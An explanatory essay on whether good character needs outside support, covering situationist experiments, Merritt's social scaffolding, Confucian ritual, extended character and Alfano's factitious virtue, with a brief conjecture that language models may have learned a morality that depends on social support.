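# Social support and virtue attribution as sources of moral consistency in people and language models

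## Why would good character need outside support?

Moral consistency is acting by the same moral standard over time and across different situations. The standard need not be a good one, since a person who always cheats is also consistent. Most people attribute consistently good conduct to good character, which they see as an inner quality that stays with a person in every situation. Some philosophers and psychologists think this explanation leaves out a lot. One view is that people behave well consistently only while they have social scaffolding, meaning relationships, roles, expectations and settings that help them keep to a standard. Another view is that virtue attribution plays a part. This means telling people that they have a good trait, such as honesty, which may lead them to act accordingly. Researchers now raise similar questions about language models, the systems behind chatbots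 such as ChatGPT and Claude, because companies steer these systems partly with written instructions and descriptions of character.

In philosophy, both views took shape in an argument about Aristotle.

### A virtue as a firm disposition

For Aristotle, a virtue of character is a disposition, a settled tendency to feel, choose and act well. It lies between too much and too little. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* gives the example of courage. A courageous person tends to feel neither more nor less fear than the situation calls for.

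Aristotle set a demanding standard for virtue. He wrote that virtuous action comes from a "firm and unchangeable" character. According to the philosopher John Doris (2002), in *Character and Consistency*, Aristotle held that misfortune may stop good people from doing all the good they otherwise would, but that they will never do what is hateful and mean. Aristotle also expected a brave person to stand firm in the most terrifying crises, not just in ordinary frightening ones.

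In *Virtue Ethics and Moral Psychology*, Upton (2009) breaks the Aristotelian account into three requirements, with honesty as her example. First, an honest person has the right states of mind, in that she cares about the truth, knows when to tell it and takes pleasure in doing so. Second, those states lead her to behave honestly, or at least to feel the right things when she cannot. Third, she does this in every kind of situation that bears on honesty, with strangers as well as friends, and whether she is tempted to steal, cheat or distort the facts.

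Most of the trouble comes from that last requirement, robustness. Doris calls a trait "robust" if a person who has it will reliably act on it even when circumstances do not favour doing so. In conditions that call for the trait, the person must show the matching behaviour with a probability *p* markedly above chance, though not every time. The useful evidence for a trait comes from situations in which good conduct is somewhat hard and people differ. If nearly everyone at a party is friendly, an observer learns little about any one guest from that guest's friendliness.

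### The hurried seminarians

Psychologists had created such situations long before philosophers took an interest in them. In December 1970, John Darley and Daniel Batson ran one at Princeton Theological Seminary, which trains ministers, and they described it in *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973). The students first filled in questionnaires about the kind of religion they held. Later each came in alone, supposedly for a study of careers, and prepared a three- to five-minute talk. Some were to speak about jobs for seminary graduates, and others about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite pass by a robbed and beaten man and a despised outsider stops to help him.

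An assistant then sent each student to the building next door to record the talk. He told some that they were late and had better hurry, some that the staff were ready for them, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. In an alley on the way, each student passed a shabbily dressed man slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned. The man worked for the experimenters and scored what each student did.

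Of the 40 students in the analysis, 16 offered some help, even if only by telling someone about the man. Among those with time to spare, 63% helped, compared with 45% of those who were on time and 10% of those who were late. The topic of the talk made no statistically significant difference, and several students on their way to speak about the Good Samaritan stepped over the man. No measure of religiosity predicted who would help.

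This famous result comes from a small sample of 40 students. The percentages correspond to five of eight students, ten of 22 and one of ten, so the most striking figure rests on ten people. The evidence about the sermon is weaker still. Of the students with the parable in mind, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others. That is a sizeable difference in the hoped-for direction, but the sample is too small to tell whether it was due to chance. The data therefore don't establish that thinking about the parable makes no difference. Hurry also left much of the variation in helping unexplained. Its correlation with helping was −0.37, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and −1 or 1 a perfect one. Squaring that figure shows that about 14% of the variation in helping was associated with hurry.

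Darley and Batson interviewed the hurried students afterwards, and nearly all recalled the man as possibly in need. Some said they had not seen it that way at the time. Others arrived looking anxious, apparently because they had decided not to stop. The experimenter was relying on them to be somewhere, and Darley and Batson concluded that conflict could explain their failure to stop better than callousness. This picture of the seminarians is much kinder than the one in most retellings. It also means that the expectations one person had expressed a few minutes earlier weighed against a stranger's need.

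### Harman and Doris against Aristotle

Situationism is the view that situations explain much of the moral conduct we usually credit to character. It began in psychology, where it set off a long dispute after 1968. From the late 1990s, Doris and Gilbert Harman, another American philosopher, applied it to ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) sets out their argument in two stages. First, if most people had the traditional virtues, careful observation would show them acting as the virtues require in many kinds of situation. It does not, so most people lack those virtues. Second, this is a problem for any ethical theory, above all Aristotle's, that relies on such traits to describe what people are like.

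Doris and Harman objected that slight influences can affect whether people behave well, not simply that people behave badly. *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (Doris, 1998) describes on its first page an experiment in which 14 of 16 people who had just found a dime in a public telephone helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, while only 1 of 25 who had found no dime did so. Later researchers had trouble replicating the result, but it illustrates the objection, since a compassionate person's help should not depend on ten cents. Doris and Harman thought such influences were too slight to override a robust trait.

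Harman and Doris's claims are easy to overstate, partly because they did not always word them the same way. Harman wrote that there may be no such thing as character. Doris wrote that people "typically lack character", but he allowed that a few might be truly virtuous. He also accepted what he called local traits, which are dispositions tied to a narrow kind of situation. The philosopher Webber gives the example of "office-party-temperance", which a person can have while still drinking too much at family gatherings.

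Defenders of Aristotle replied that he himself thought virtue rare, which is a good but incomplete answer. If only a few people have virtue, he would have expected most students at a seminary to walk past a sick man. Doris responds that the theory then loses much of its appeal, which came from the promise that ordinary people with the right upbringing could become virtuous, or nearly so. Other critics reinterpreted the experiments, suggesting that a person who keeps going, or obeys, may be acting on a different virtue that seems more urgent at that moment. Darley and Batson's own discussion of conflict lends this some support.

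The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that very few psychologists today would accept the claims situationists made in the 1960s and 1970s, and that broad personality traits are again central to the field. This makes Harman's suggestion that there may be no character at all hard to sustain, but it does not show that people have virtues, because a trait such as extraversion is not a moral achievement.

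People's good conduct depends on circumstances more than they expect. The best evidence comes from Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. According to Doris, people who only heard the experiment described predicted that at most 1 or 2% of volunteers would go to the end of the scale. In a standard version, 65% did. Doris concludes from this gap that, for example, a married person invited to dinner by a colleague after a long flirtation would do better to decline than to trust their own good character over dinner and wine.

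### Steady over time, uneven across situations

The oldest large study in this tradition was run in the 1920s by Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May. They gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal in classwork, games and athletic contests when the children thought no one would find out. If honesty were one firm disposition, a child who was honest in one test should have been honest in the others, but the link was weak. The average correlation usually quoted from the 1928 report is 0.23, which means that a child's conduct in one kind of test accounted for about 5% of the differences between children in another. Hartshorne and May concluded, as quoted in *Character and Consistency*, that honesty is no "inner entity" but "a function of the situation."

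Doris distinguishes two meanings of "consistent". *Stability* means that a person acts the same way whenever much the same situation recurs. *Consistency across situations* means that the person also does so when the situations differ, including when good conduct is harder. A girl might copy from the answer key whenever her teacher leaves one on the desk, but never take a coin from a classmate's bag. Her behavior is stable in both situations, and anyone who knew her could predict it, but a single score for honesty would describe her badly. A low correlation between different tests is evidence against consistency across situations, but not against stability, which situationists readily accept.

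Work on aggression at a children's summer camp points the same way. Walter Mischel, whose 1968 book had started the dispute in psychology, and his colleagues found that one child would become verbally aggressive when a peer teased him and another would not. Each child had his own pattern of "if this happens, then he does that". Averaging a child's conduct over all situations would hide this pattern. Someone who knew it could say quite a lot about what the child would do next, though not in terms of broad virtues.

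Stability also helps explain why people so naturally believe in firm character. Most people keep the same home, the same job and the same few dozen acquaintances, and even close friends see only part of that routine. A man may look thoroughly honest because he keeps meeting the same few situations that call for honesty and does well in them. Doris thinks the regularity people observe in behavior comes mainly from regular situations rather than robust traits. If he is even partly right, a change in surroundings puts a person's steadiness at risk, and good surroundings can help maintain it.

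### Two proposals, and a claim they do not make

Supporters of social scaffolding accept that people are less firm on their own than Aristotle hoped, but they add that people are rarely on their own. Maria Merritt answered the situationists by arguing that lasting relationships and settings can keep good conduct steady. On this view, people should put a fair amount of their moral effort into choosing and keeping the right company and institutions.

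Virtue attribution is meant to work through a person's beliefs, including her beliefs about what others believe. If others call a woman honest and she comes to think of herself that way, she may act honestly to stay the person she and they take her to be. The philosopher Mark Alfano calls the resulting imitation of a virtue "factitious virtue". The attribution may be false at first, but its supporters claim that believing it can make it truer.

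Both proposals allow that people have dispositions of their own, which differ from one person to the next, but they disagree with the Aristotelian about what sustains those dispositions. They are therefore distinct from the claim that character does not exist, which leaves nothing for outside support to steady. Upton reports that Harman took that claim as a reason to work on situations, in private life and in public policy, and to stop trying to develop virtue. An experimenter can also test the two proposals against each other. If scaffolding sustains the dispositions, conduct should slip when the scaffolding is removed. If attribution sustains them, a few words about a person's honesty should change what the person does later, even when everything else in the situation stays the same.

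Language models may also need outside support for good character because of how developers train them. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, most of it by people, and can then continue almost any document in almost any voice. In post-training, developers train the model to behave as an assistant, using examples of good answers and rewards for answers that human or automated judges prefer. When the model goes into use, a developer or deploying company usually adds a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation that sets out the model's role and rules. The system prompt changes how the model behaves without changing what it has learned, much as an employer's instruction may for a person. When the people who wrote the pretraining text kept their promises, they did so among friends, colleagues, courts and neighbours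 who would have noticed if they had not. A model that learned from their writing may have learned a morality that people keep up only with support, and then been put to work without most of that support. This is a conjecture, because post-training may instil a firmer morality, or one that fails in its own ways, and the situationists' experiments on people cannot settle which.

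## How do relationships and settings keep a person's conduct steady?

In 2000, Maria Merritt answered the situationists by accepting most of their evidence but disputing the conclusions they drew from it. Even if robust traits are rare, most of us know someone who has been dependably kind or fair for years, and that steadiness still needs explaining.

Merritt explained steady moral conduct by the "sustaining social contribution" of relationships and settings. A person keeps to her standards partly because her family, friends and colleagues continue to expect it of her. Everyone agrees that children need this kind of help, but Merritt thought that adults' virtues probably also depend on particular people and places for as long as those virtues last.

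Sarkissian (2010), in *Minor Tweaks, Major Payoffs*, sets out the rest of Merritt's argument. The great strength of virtue ethics is its account of a flourishing life, and a person whose virtues depend on her surroundings may still flourish. She therefore doesn't need what Merritt called "motivational self-sufficiency of character", a character that moves her to act well whatever her surroundings. If hardly anyone can achieve that, it is at least an open question whether people should try. They may do better to look for surroundings that support the virtues they have.

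Aristotle wanted virtuous action to come from a firm and unchangeable character, so conduct that depends on a person's surroundings is a problem for his view. Suppose a nurse has been patient with difficult people for ten years, on a ward where all the staff are patient. She moves to a ward where the staff make fun of such people, and within months she is as curt as the rest. An Aristotelian would have to conclude that she never had the virtue of patience, only good habits and good colleagues. Aristotle gave upbringing and friends a large part in forming character, but on the usual reading he expected the finished character to last without their support.

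On David Hume's account, the nurse's patience was a virtue for the ten years it lasted. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739-40), Hume held that a quality of mind is a virtue if people approve of it when they set their own interests aside and consider how useful or agreeable it is to its owner and to others. He did care that such qualities last, since a passing mood reveals little about anyone, but his test doesn't depend on what makes them last. Merritt therefore proposed to model virtue ethics on Hume. Anyone who accepts this view must also accept that the nurse had a virtue and lost it by changing jobs. People already talk this way about physical fitness, which they expect to lose in a year without exercise, though it sounds odd to say it of a virtue.

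Aristotelians can also defend their theory by treating virtue as an ideal and pointing to a few rare people, or exemplars, who come near enough to it to guide everyone else. Ratti, drawing on Merritt in *Virtue Ethics, Exemplars, and Social Psychology*, thinks this rescues the theory but sacrifices its main attraction. Virtue ethics was supposed to start from people's own motives rather than the abstract rules or calculations its rivals start from, and an ideal that almost nobody can reach seems just as abstract. This objection is only partly convincing, because an admirable person is much more concrete than a formula. The bigger problem is that copying an exemplar can be dangerous for someone who lacks the exemplar's firmness. In Doris's example of dinner with a flirtatious colleague, a perfectly faithful spouse could safely accept the invitation, but most people would be wiser to decline.

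### What one ally changes

Some of the experiments that made situationism famous also have versions with added social support. In a variation of his obedience experiment reported in 1965, Milgram seated each volunteer beside two actors posing as volunteers. One actor refused to go on after 150 volts and the other after 210. Of the 40 real volunteers, 36 stopped before the end, so only 10% obeyed fully, compared with 65% in the standard version. The experimenter had the same authority in both versions and the volunteers came from the same kind of background, but in this one they sat with two people who refused to continue.

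Solomon Asch found something similar in the 1950s with much milder pressure. He asked students which of three lines matched a fourth in length, a question that people almost never get wrong when alone. Each student answered in a group of actors who, on most rounds, all gave the same wrong answer aloud. The students went along with the group on about 37% of those rounds. When a student had one ally who answered correctly, the student made such errors only about a quarter as often.

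The allies in these experiments were strangers whom the volunteers had met minutes before, so support does not have to come from a deep relationship. It may not even have worked through loyalty or approval. Some of the volunteers who quit after Milgram's actors did may only have needed to see that a person could leave the machine without anything terrible happening. Individuals still differed, since a third of Milgram's volunteers stopped without any ally and one in ten continued despite having two.

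These results don't show whether support has a lasting effect. Each session ended within an hour or so, and we can't predict what a person will do alone the following year from seeing them defy one experimenter beside two rebels. Asch did test what happened when students lost their ally partway through. When the ally joined the majority, the student's errors rose at once to about the level of students who had never had an ally. Errors rose less when the ally left the room with a plausible excuse. Some of the benefit therefore lasted at least a few minutes after the ally left, but standing up to the group with a partner did not make students reliably able to do so alone. This is roughly what Merritt's view predicts, though the evidence would be much stronger if it came from months of friendship rather than a dozen or so rounds of judging lines.

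Sometimes the support, or the lack of it, comes from how people interpret a situation. Sarkissian describes an experiment by Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), in which students played a game where everyone gains from cooperation but each player is tempted to exploit the others. Other residents of their dormitories had rated how cooperative the players were, but these ratings hardly predicted who would cooperate. The name of the game mattered far more. Two-thirds cooperated when it was called the "Community Game", and one-third when it was called the "Wall Street Game". Perhaps players inferred from the name what to expect from one another, which matters because anyone who cooperates alone loses out.

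### Choosing one's situations

If company and setting matter this much, it makes sense to choose them well. Doris recommends that people put less effort into building a character that can withstand any circumstances, and more into noticing which circumstances affect what they do. Harman similarly advised people who want to drink less to avoid places where others drink, and people who want to eat less to stay out of the kitchen. Sarkissian calls this the "seek/avoid strategy" and points out that philosophers on both sides of the dispute have adopted it. Defenders of virtue such as Steven Samuels and William Casebeer hope that practising in favourable settings will gradually make a person's virtues more robust, while Harman recommended the strategy without expecting that result.

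Sarkissian notes that staying out of bars seems to take some of the willpower that Harman wanted to do without. That is a fair objection, but it doesn't defeat Harman's proposal. Declining an invitation days ahead is usually easier than refusing a third drink that night, so even a person with modest self-control can use it when it is most likely to work.

The strategy has more serious limits. A person cannot avoid every setting that brings out the worst in her. Sarkissian gives the example of a man whose in-laws irritate him but who must keep seeing them for the sake of people he loves. Moral commitments can also require spending time with people who aren't virtuous, as the work of a prison chaplain or an anti-corruption investigator does. And many situations become good or bad only through what people do once they are there.

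If finding a coin or a few minutes' delay can change what someone does, as situationists report, the situations worth seeking or avoiding may differ in details that nobody notices. Sarkissian's example is the gifts that drug companies give to doctors. Voluntary guidelines in 1991 limited these gifts to $100, on the assumption that pens and calendars were harmless. Later studies found that even small gifts were associated with more prescriptions overall and more prescriptions for new drugs of unproven benefit. Many doctors accepted that contact with drug companies threatens doctors' independence in general but denied that it threatened their own. People this poor at noticing an influence will not avoid it by being careful, but a hospital that bans the gifts can protect all its doctors, including those who think they don't need protection.

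This makes the strategy more useful for large and familiar features of life than for small ones. A recovering gambler knows to avoid casinos, but nobody can arrange to keep finding coins. Merritt's proposal concerns large features such as jobs, marriages and circles of friends, which last for years and affect people in ways they have some idea of. Her view can therefore hold even if many of the smaller influences can't be managed or turn out not to be real.

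### Confucian manners and ritual

Sarkissian's main objection to seeking and avoiding situations is that it treats them as places people enter or stay away from. When a person is with others, her situation consists largely of those people, and what they do depends partly on how she behaves towards them, because she is part of their situation too. He finds this idea well developed in the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius.

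The *Analects* pays a surprising amount of attention to posture, facial expression and tone of voice. The tenth of its twenty books is almost entirely about how Confucius carried himself. When he met someone in mourning dress, for example, he took on a solemn expression, even if he knew the person well. His disciple Master Zeng, when he was dying, said that a gentleman keeps violence and arrogance away by attending to his demeanour, and invites trust by attending to his expression. Manner also mattered because Confucius and his followers were trying to persuade warlike rulers to govern for the benefit of common people, and a badly judged manner could make a ruler stop listening to them, or worse.

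Confucian ritual, or *li*, includes ceremonies such as funerals and the everyday conduct expected of a son, a host or a minister. It helps with moral consistency in a way that general good intentions cannot, because it prescribes what to do when feelings are least reliable. A tired official who meets a mourner knows what expression to adopt without having to summon compassion, so the mourner gets the respect he is due. Confucians also expected years of practice to change the person, so that respect would come more naturally. Edward Slingerland, a scholar of early China, argued in 2011 that combining long training with a carefully arranged environment lets Confucian ethics withstand much of the situationist critique. On this view, practising a ritual works on both a person's character and her surroundings.

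Sarkissian cites modern psychology as evidence that small signals affect other people. Friedman and Riggio (1981) put one very expressive person in a room with two unexpressive ones and asked them not to speak. After a short wait, the unexpressive people had picked up some of the expressive person's mood, but the expressive person had not picked up theirs. Other researchers found that smiling increased trust between strangers playing for real money. These results make it plausible that good manners help an encounter go well, but they don't show that manners make anyone more honest or compassionate over a lifetime, which is the larger Confucian claim. Ritual can also sustain bad conduct. A court in which everyone knows their place may be both courteous and cruel, and its courtesy may make the cruelty harder to challenge.

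### When a friend becomes part of someone's character

Some philosophers hold that social support can be part of a person's character, as well as an outside influence on it. They draw on Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued in 1998 that a tool outside the head can sometimes be part of a person's thinking. The standard objection is that something can influence a person's mind or character without being part of it. A mathematician's pencil affects her calculations, but it doesn't follow that the pencil is part of her mind.

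Alfano and Skorburg, in *The Embedded and Extended Character Hypotheses*, grant that this objection is strong and propose a test to answer it. The test uses dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how things change over time. A system has a set of possible states and a law, L(x, u), that determines its next state from its present state, x, and its parameters, u, which shape how it changes. For example, a plant's height is a state, and the amount of light the plant receives is a parameter because it affects how fast the plant grows. For Alfano and Skorburg, two systems are coupled when the states of one keep setting parameters of the other, so a single bump or chance remark is not enough.

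The next part of the test is the direction and size of the influence. It may run one way, as when sunlight governs the plant's growth but the plant has no noticeable effect on the sun. It may also run both ways but very unequally. When Alfano and Skorburg were writing, the singer Justin Bieber had over 52 million followers on Twitter, about 7% of its users. He could affect what people there talked about, but they affected him much more. Alfano and Skorburg use the word *embedded* for both kinds of case. A person's character is embedded if it depends heavily on things outside her that are not themselves part of it. They include the effect of racial stereotypes on a student's exam results, because one student's marks can do little to change a stereotype.

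A person's character is *extended*, meaning that it partly consists of something outside the person, only if the two influence each other continuously and roughly equally. Alfano and Skorburg's model for this is a parasite that destroys most of a fish's tongue and attaches itself to the stump. The fish then uses the parasite to hold its prey, and the parasite lives off the fish. Neither animal's life can be understood without the other, and it seems natural to call the parasite the fish's tongue.

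Friendship is their more appealing example. Ashley and Azim are best friends who see each other three or four days a week. Each cares whether the other is a good person and what the other thinks of them, and each knows that the other cares. When Ashley is planning something and Azim doesn't object, she assumes he has no strong objection. When he is absent, she asks herself how he would react. Her idea of him is imperfect, but she corrects it whenever he surprises her, and he does the same with his idea of her. If Azim starts to behave badly in Ashley's eyes, she lets him know, and if he carries on, she lets him know again, more firmly. She would keep responding for as long as he needed it. This makes the arrangement steady, because he has many chances to correct himself even if one reminder fails.

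This is a persuasive account of how friends help each other behave well, but a less convincing argument that one friend is literally part of the other's character. Ashley and Azim are invented, and Alfano and Skorburg describe them so that their influence on each other is balanced. They cite studies of feedback between romantic partners but say that similar research on friends has not yet been done. They also admit that balance is a matter of degree, so there is no sharp line between embedded and extended character. A critic could accept all the feedback they describe and still insist that Ashley and Azim have two separate characters that strongly affect each other. It is hard to see what observation would settle this, because on either view Azim's conduct may worsen if Ashley moves away.

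The difference between one-way and mutual influence still matters in practice, because a friend who can be influenced may change the expectations that help keep a person's conduct steady.

### A toy example

The numbers below are invented to illustrate this point and come from no study. Let *x* be how well a person behaves and *y* how well a friend expects him to behave, with 1 as the standard they both begin with. Something goes wrong, perhaps a bad month at work, and *x* drops to 0.4 while *y* is still 1. From then on, the person's conduct at each step is half his previous conduct and half his friend's expectation:

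new *x* = 0.5*x* + 0.5*y*

Suppose first that the friend's expectation never changes. Then *y* stays at 1, the gap between conduct and expectation halves at every step, and *x* climbs back towards 1. Now suppose that the friend learns from what she sees and lowers her expectation a little when he disappoints her:

new *y* = 0.8*y* + 0.2*x*

Conduct and expectation now approach each other. With these weights, 2*x* + 5*y* stays constant after the shock. It starts at 2 × 0.4 + 5 × 1 = 5.8, so *x* and *y* both approach 5.8 ÷ 7, or about 0.83. Without a friend or anything else to pull the person back, *x* stays at 0.4.

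| Steps after the shock | Conduct with no friend | Conduct with an unchanging friend | Conduct with a friend who adjusts | That friend's expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| In the long run | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The friend who adjusts helps a lot, but unlike an unchanging friend, she does not bring him all the way back to 1 after each shock, so the loss builds up. If a second shock again cuts his conduct to 0.4, they end up at about 0.71, and after a third, at about 0.62. Each time they settle on a slightly lower standard, and neither may notice, because by then his conduct matches what she expects.

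By Alfano and Skorburg's test, even the friend who adjusts provides only embedded character, because the influence is mutual but unequal. At each step, his conduct moves halfway towards her expectation, while her expectation moves only a fifth of the way towards his conduct. If her expectation also moved halfway, the influence would be balanced and the friendship might count as extended character, but his conduct and her expectation would both settle at 0.7 after one step. In this example, then, less of the original standard survives a lapse by one of them when the influence is more equal.

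Real friendships are more complicated than the equation. A person usually has some standards of his own that pull him back, which the no-friend case leaves out, and a friend may become firmer when he slips. A friend whose expectations never change might also be a bad friend. If her expectations were low, they would pull him back down whenever he tried to improve, and his moral consistency would be high even though his conduct was bad.

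### Why good friendships end

The friend in the toy example never leaves, and Aristotle thought that the best friendships last too. He called a friendship complete when two people love each other for their good character, and not just for the pleasure or advantage they get from each other. He also thought that these friends improve by correcting each other, which is close to what Ashley and Azim do.

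Kristjansson (2018), in *Ten un-Aristotelian reasons for the instability of Aristotelian character friendships*, argues that Aristotle was too optimistic about how stable character friendships are. He argues that friends who are roughly equal may be at different stages of moral development, or may develop in different directions. They may also find it hard to begin such a friendship or to trust each other enough. People like to have their view of themselves confirmed, and a friend who is supposed to correct them will not always do that. He also argues that unequal friends, such as a teacher and a disciple, may want different things from the friendship. The stronger friend may become paternalistic, and both may keep playing their old roles after the disciple has grown up.

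The reason most relevant to moral support is what Kristjansson calls substitutability. If Ashley values Azim for his virtues, she seems to have a reason to leave him when she meets someone with more of them. A disciple might likewise prefer an evening with a wise new teacher to one with a fellow disciple. The philosopher Talbot Brewer replies that friends are not interchangeable, because no newcomer could match their shared history. Kristjansson accepts this for old friendships but points out that many friendships are new. First-year university students may form several close friendships based on character, and some of these fade as more rewarding ones come along. The problem is worst where a friend's support depends on admiration, since a serious lapse by Azim would give Ashley a reason to leave when he most needs her to stay.

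Kristjansson says that most people have had a stable friendship of this kind or have seen one up close, and he doesn't claim that such friendships always fail. He acknowledges that his evidence is partly his own experience and what he calls armchair psychology. He knew of no study that had followed different types of friendship over time. Without such a study, nobody can say how often these friendships break down, or how much the friends' conduct changes when they do.

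Someone who takes Merritt's advice would be sensible to rely on more than one person. If a man's wife, colleagues and oldest friend all expect him to be honest, he can lose any one of them and the others will still expect it. But people sometimes lose these supports all at once. Emigrating, going to prison or losing a job in a town built around one employer can simultaneously remove many of the people and routines that kept someone's conduct steady.

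## How could calling someone honest make them act honestly?

A person's self-concept is her beliefs about what kind of person she is. Her friends and colleagues help her form it, and she keeps it if she emigrates. If they always treated her as honest, she probably thinks of herself as honest, and she may hand in a lost wallet in a city where nobody knows her. Alfano thinks people can improve one another's conduct by changing each other's self-concepts.

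In *Friendship and the Structure of Trust*, Alfano sets out what factitious virtue requires. For example, a woman with factitious generosity must think of herself as generous and know that others think she is, and they must know that she knows this.

Alfano thinks the expectations of others are necessary because he doubts that a good self-concept is enough. He uses this to explain moral licensing, in which people behave worse after showing that they are good. He argues that the people in those experiments may have come to think better of themselves, but nobody had publicly credited them with a virtue. If he is right, the emigrant still has her self-concept but has lost the expectations that also kept her honest, and she will need new neighbours who think well of her.

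### Placebos and stock-market panics

Alfano's dissertation, *Factitious Virtue* (2011), compares virtue attribution with two more familiar cases of a belief that comes true because people hold it. One is the placebo. A patient takes a sugar pill for a headache and feels better because she expects to. She reasons that her headache will go if she takes the pill, and that she has taken it, so her headache will go. Her reasoning is valid and her conclusion turns out to be true, but she had no good grounds for the first premise, since the pill contains nothing that relieves pain. Alfano's own example is a woman whose cancer goes into remission after a televangelist prays over her, but a headache is a safer example because placebos are much better at easing symptoms such as pain than at shrinking tumours.

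Alfano thinks that when a teacher calls a child tidy, the child reasons in much the same way. The child concludes from the teacher's remark that they are tidy, and so that they will act tidily. The remark is poor evidence that the child is tidy, but the child who believes it still cleans the room.

Alfano also compares calling someone honest to making a self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose Ben Bernanke, who headed the US central bank when Alfano was writing, had announced one Sunday evening, with no evidence, that the stock market would crash the next day. Investors who believed him would sell. Investors who thought he was lying would also have a reason to sell if they expected enough other people to believe him. Even someone who thought nobody believed him might sell, for fear that others would overestimate the number of believers. If enough people sold for these reasons, the market would crash,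 and the few who had trusted others to be sensible would be left with worthless shares.

Alfano points out that a crash would have been less likely if Bernanke had whispered the same words to each investor separately. Each would have heard the prediction without knowing that the others had. A public announcement creates what game theorists call common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This is why Alfano wants people to attribute virtues in public. When a manager tells a meeting that Maria is honest about her expenses, Maria learns that her colleagues will now expect honest claims from her, and her colleagues know that she has learned this.

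Maria may still suspect that everyone else in the department pads their claims. This matters if she is what the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri calls a conditional norm follower, someone who prefers to follow a rule provided that enough others follow it and expect her to do the same. Alfano cites an experiment suggesting that roughly half of people have such preferences. If the manager praises only Maria, she learns that others expect her to be honest, but not whether they will be honest themselves. If the manager instead calls the whole department honest, and people believe it, Maria can expect her colleagues to be honest and knows they expect the same of her. Honesty then becomes what game theorists call an equilibrium, in which nobody has a reason to change what they do as long as the others carry on. Alfano therefore predicts that attributing a virtue to a whole group works better than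 attributing it to each member separately.

### When the words should work

Calling someone honest often does nothing, and Alfano's theory explains why. The attribution has to be plausible. If a neighbour told Ebenezer Scrooge that he was generous, Scrooge would scoff. Attribution works best just after the person has done something that fits the description. A cashier who has just run down the street to return a customer's change has a reason to believe the customer who calls her honest. At another time, she might only suspect that the customer wants something. Alfano adds that the words work better when they seem sincere, when they credit her with something under her control, and when they match what she already believed about herself. This limits the technique, because the people who are easiest to persuade that they are honest often already try to be.

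The person also needs a roughly correct idea of the virtue. Alfano imagines a man who has long been unreasonable but thinks he is perfectly reasonable. If someone calls him reasonable, he will see no need to change and may get worse. The philosopher Neera Badhwar, who reviewed Alfano's 2013 book on the subject for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, similarly worries that a dishonest politician whom people call honest might simply conclude that he has fooled them. Alfano admits that modesty may be an exception to the theory, since it is hard to stay modest while taking pride in one's modesty.

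If attributing virtues to people makes them better, attributing vices ought to make them worse, and Alfano advises against attributing vices. He thinks moral exhortation has a milder form of the same problem. A father who tells his daughter that she should be honest implies that she is not honest now, and she may come to believe it.

### What trust does to the person trusted

Alfano explains how this might work by looking at trust. When you trust someone openly, you let her know that you think she is trustworthy, usually without saying so. His main example comes from a 1995 paper by the philosopher Philip Pettit. A motorist in an unfamiliar city sees a bus with the sign "Downtown" and follows it. He realises that the driver may find it alarming to have a car stop whenever she stops, so he pulls up beside her and explains. Until then he was merely relying on her, but now she knows that he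 is, and he knows that she knows.

Pettit expects the driver to take more care over the motorist after this conversation because people want others to think well of them. The motorist has shown that he thinks well of her by relying on her, and she can keep his good opinion only by proving reliable. She doesn't need to be fond of him or especially devoted to duty. Pettit called this "the cunning of trust" because the motorist gets reliable conduct out of a motive that is not especially admirable.

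Alfano adds that people are loss-averse, meaning that they usually mind losing something more than they enjoyed gaining it. Suppose, for illustration, that the driver values gaining the motorist's good opinion at 10, keeping it once she has it at 20, and speeding off to make up lost time at 15. She would not wait just to earn his good opinion, because she would be giving up 15 to gain 10. But if he trusts her before she has earned it, she already has his good opinion. Speeding off would then gain her 15 and lose her 20, so she waits for him.

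Alfano proposes that self-esteem may work in the same way. When the motorist shows that he thinks the driver trustworthy, she may come to agree with him. She enjoys this improved view of herself and would hate to lose it. She could betray him and still think of herself as trustworthy, but only by deceiving herself. If she finds that difficult, the easiest way to keep her view of herself is to act in a trustworthy way. In Pettit's version, she wants to prove her trustworthiness to the motorist. Alfano's version could also explain why she behaves well when the motorist will never find out, because she wants to prove it to herself.

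A self-concept also affects what a person notices and what occurs to her. A woman who thinks of herself as honest and gets too much change may see at once that the shop has made a mistake, without asking whether she could get away with keeping the extra money. This is not always an improvement. Alfano's own example is a man who thinks of himself as honourable and is therefore quicker to notice insults and want revenge for them.

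These ideas are plausible, but applying loss aversion to honesty is a guess. The best-known experiments on loss aversion involved money and objects such as coffee mugs. The loss of a mug is obvious to its owner, but a person who has let someone down can usually find an excuse that preserves her good opinion of herself.

Victoria McGeer explains this through hope in *Trust, hope and empowerment* (2008). To hope, in her sense, is to trust someone further than the evidence supports. For example, a mother might leave her sixteen-year-old son in charge of the house for a weekend, although he let her down last time. He may not clearly know what he cares about or what he is capable of. People in that state often look for a role model, but an admired stranger can seem impossible to emulate. His mother's trust gives him a more attainable model, a responsible person he can recognise as himself. In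 McGeer's words, he thinks, "I want to be as she already sees me to be."

In McGeer's explanation, as Alfano summarises it, the son learns something about himself from his mother's trust. Some actions come to seem possible to him and others out of the question, and he comes to share some of her confidence. Her approval may also please him, but the explanation doesn't depend on that.

### Finding out the reason

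McGeer developed her account partly because she thought Pettit's was unstable. Suppose the bus driver discovers that the motorist has no particular opinion of her character. He stopped to explain only because he had read Pettit and knew that people who feel trusted like to live up to that trust. She now sees that he thought she was vain enough to steer. She never had the esteem she was trying to keep, so it no longer gives her a reason to live up to his trust. The esteem mechanism therefore works only while the person doesn't suspect that someone is using it on her.

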